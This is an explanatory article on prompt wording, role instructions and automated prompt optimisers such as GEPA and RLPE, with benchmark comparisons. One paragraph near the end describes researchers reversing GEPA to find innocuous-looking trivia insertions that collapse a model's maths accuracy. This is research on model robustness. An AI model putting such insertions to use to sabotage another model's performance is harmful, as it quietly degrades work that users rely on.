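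In 2026, OpenAI put role definitions back at the top of its recommended prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. The role in the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*'s template is one or two sentences on the model's "function, context, and job", which is closer to a job description than to a claim of brilliance. The guide separates personality (how the assistant sounds) from collaboration style (such as when it asks questions or checks its work). OpenAI's newer guide to GPT-6 covers writing style and initiative but doesn't suggest giving the model an expert role.

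Google's advice depends on the audience. Google Cloud lists a persona as an optional part of a prompt and notes that it can influence tone. It tells developers to remove flattery and emotional pressure, tactics that helped with some early models but no longer do. Google's guide to Gemini 3 warns that the model sometimes follows its persona so closely that it ignores other instructions. A short Google guide for everyday users still defines the persona as "The expertise you want AI to draw from".

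None of these guides gives test results for its advice on roles. They show what developers now expect a role to do, and most of the guides no longer say that a role will make answers better.

### Software can still find better prompts

If wording no longer mattered, a program that searched for better prompts would find nothing. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced one of the best-known programs of this kind. It leaves the model's weights alone and repeats a loop:

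1. Pick an existing prompt and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Show a language model the attempts, the scores and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message.
3. Have that model work out what went wrong and write a revised prompt.
4. Run the revision on the same few tasks. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a larger validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

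GEPA keeps the prompts that score best on at least one validation task. It chooses which one to revise in proportion to how many tasks each leads, so if one prompt leads on six tasks and another on four, it picks the first 60% of the time. This lets GEPA build on a prompt that has a mediocre average but contains a useful lesson. On four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the best average.

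Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1. They ran both on Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
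| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100. That makes GEPA much more efficient, but it doesn't show that prompts work better than training in general. The paper mentions reinforcement learning projects that use hundreds of thousands of attempts.

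In the HotpotQA system, the model reads a summary of the first search results and writes a second search query. The starting prompt told it only to produce a query from the question and the summary. GEPA's version added that the first search had already used the original question, and that the new query had to find documents the first search had missed. It also gave an example: if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

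Most of this prompt describes the system and specifies the task, with no magic phrases. A new employee would need the same explanation. That would also explain why GEPA gained most on the two document tasks and lost to reinforcement learning on AIME, where the maths problems need little explanation.

Prompts full of task information should also work on other models. The ones written for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0, not far below the 65.2 it reached with prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found much less transfer. GEPA's prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%, but it did worse than hand-written prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores are all multiples of 1/36, so the test may have had only 36 questions, which would make the algebra gain four questions.

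### On newer models, the gains depend on the task

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, October 2026) tested GEPA on two recent open reasoning models, starting from one-line prompts. On 250 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from complete answers in a format the scoring program could read. Qwen also got more problems right.

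On HotpotQA, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the starting prompt. This result doesn't test whether Agrawal's largest gain replicates, because the task was different. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models ten paragraphs containing the answer, so there was no search system to explain. In a pilot that began with a carefully written prompt, neither GEPA nor a second optimiser, SkillOpt, found any improvement.

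They also found that one optimiser, SkillOpt, overfitted to its validation set. It raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 0.620 to 0.776 on the questions it used for selection, but on new questions the score fell by about 3 points.

A program can also write a prompt that beats a hand-written one, though usually by less. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), one model reviewed another's use of software tools. When a program called GEPA rewrote the reviewer's prompt, results improved by 1.5 and 2.8 points on two categories of test. The new prompt was 4.5 times as long and added detailed error criteria and rules for edge cases.

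In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts. It reads ten attempts by another model, each marked right or wrong, and writes one prompt for all later questions. Training rewards it only for how well that prompt works. With its prompts, the open model gpt-oss-20b solved 51.6% of a set of puzzles, compared with 44.8% with prompts from GPT-5.6 Sol, 41.4% with prompts from Claude Opus 5 and about 35% with the puzzle alone. But Opus 5's prompts did best on block-stacking plans.

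A small specialist can sometimes write better prompts than a far more capable general model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompting is only clear communication. But gpt-oss-20b was running at its lowest reasoning setting, and Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks where it does much better with more reasoning. A higher setting might bring some of the same gain without a new prompt. Prompting also made no difference on many questions, and removing them cut the training data for some benchmarks by up to half.

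Wording still matters, and the clearest sign is a prompt designed to make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the goal of GEPA, a prompt optimizer, so that it searched for harmless-looking additions that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025. It inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, which contradicted nothing in the instructions and which a person would have ignored. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "final answer" instead of a number.

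All these studies optimised prompts for small or mid-sized models, or for models from before the second half of 2026, so it isn't clear how much automated prompt search would improve a system built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. If it does bring similar gains there, software will probably take over much of the rewording. People will still have to specify the task by providing the test cases and deciding how to score the results. For a lease review, someone has to decide whether missing a hidden fee is worse than raising a false alarm before an optimiser can improve the prompt.

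### Which role instructions look durable

Expert roles such as "You are a world-class physicist" are the least likely to last. They seldom raised accuracy in tests, developers have mostly stopped recommending them for that purpose, and the long excerpt of GEPA's HotpotQA prompt contains no expert role. Roles that call for less ability are more likely to last. For example, a trainee teacher who wants to practise on a confused pupil has to ask the model to make a pupil's mistakes, because no developer would make that the default.

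Users will always need some way to set the audience and tone, because the same person may want a blunt summary now and a tactful letter to their landlord later. Memory can supply the preferences that stay the same, and users can set the rest with a role or a direct description. "Answer as a lawyer" is quick to type, but it doesn't specify which of a lawyer's habits the user wants. Roles have also made models worse at following strict format rules, so describing the reader and tone directly is often safer.

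Roles that define a product's character seem the most likely to last. Anthropic gives the example of AcmeBot, an assistant that analyses technical documents for a fictional company, keeps a concise, professional tone and never reveals confidential information. Companies that build on the same model want different characters, so no single default can suit them all. When a new model comes out, a company can reuse its paragraph of instructions and retest it, whereas it would have to repeat any fine-tuning. OpenAI advises keeping such descriptions short and not using personality to make up for unclear goals.
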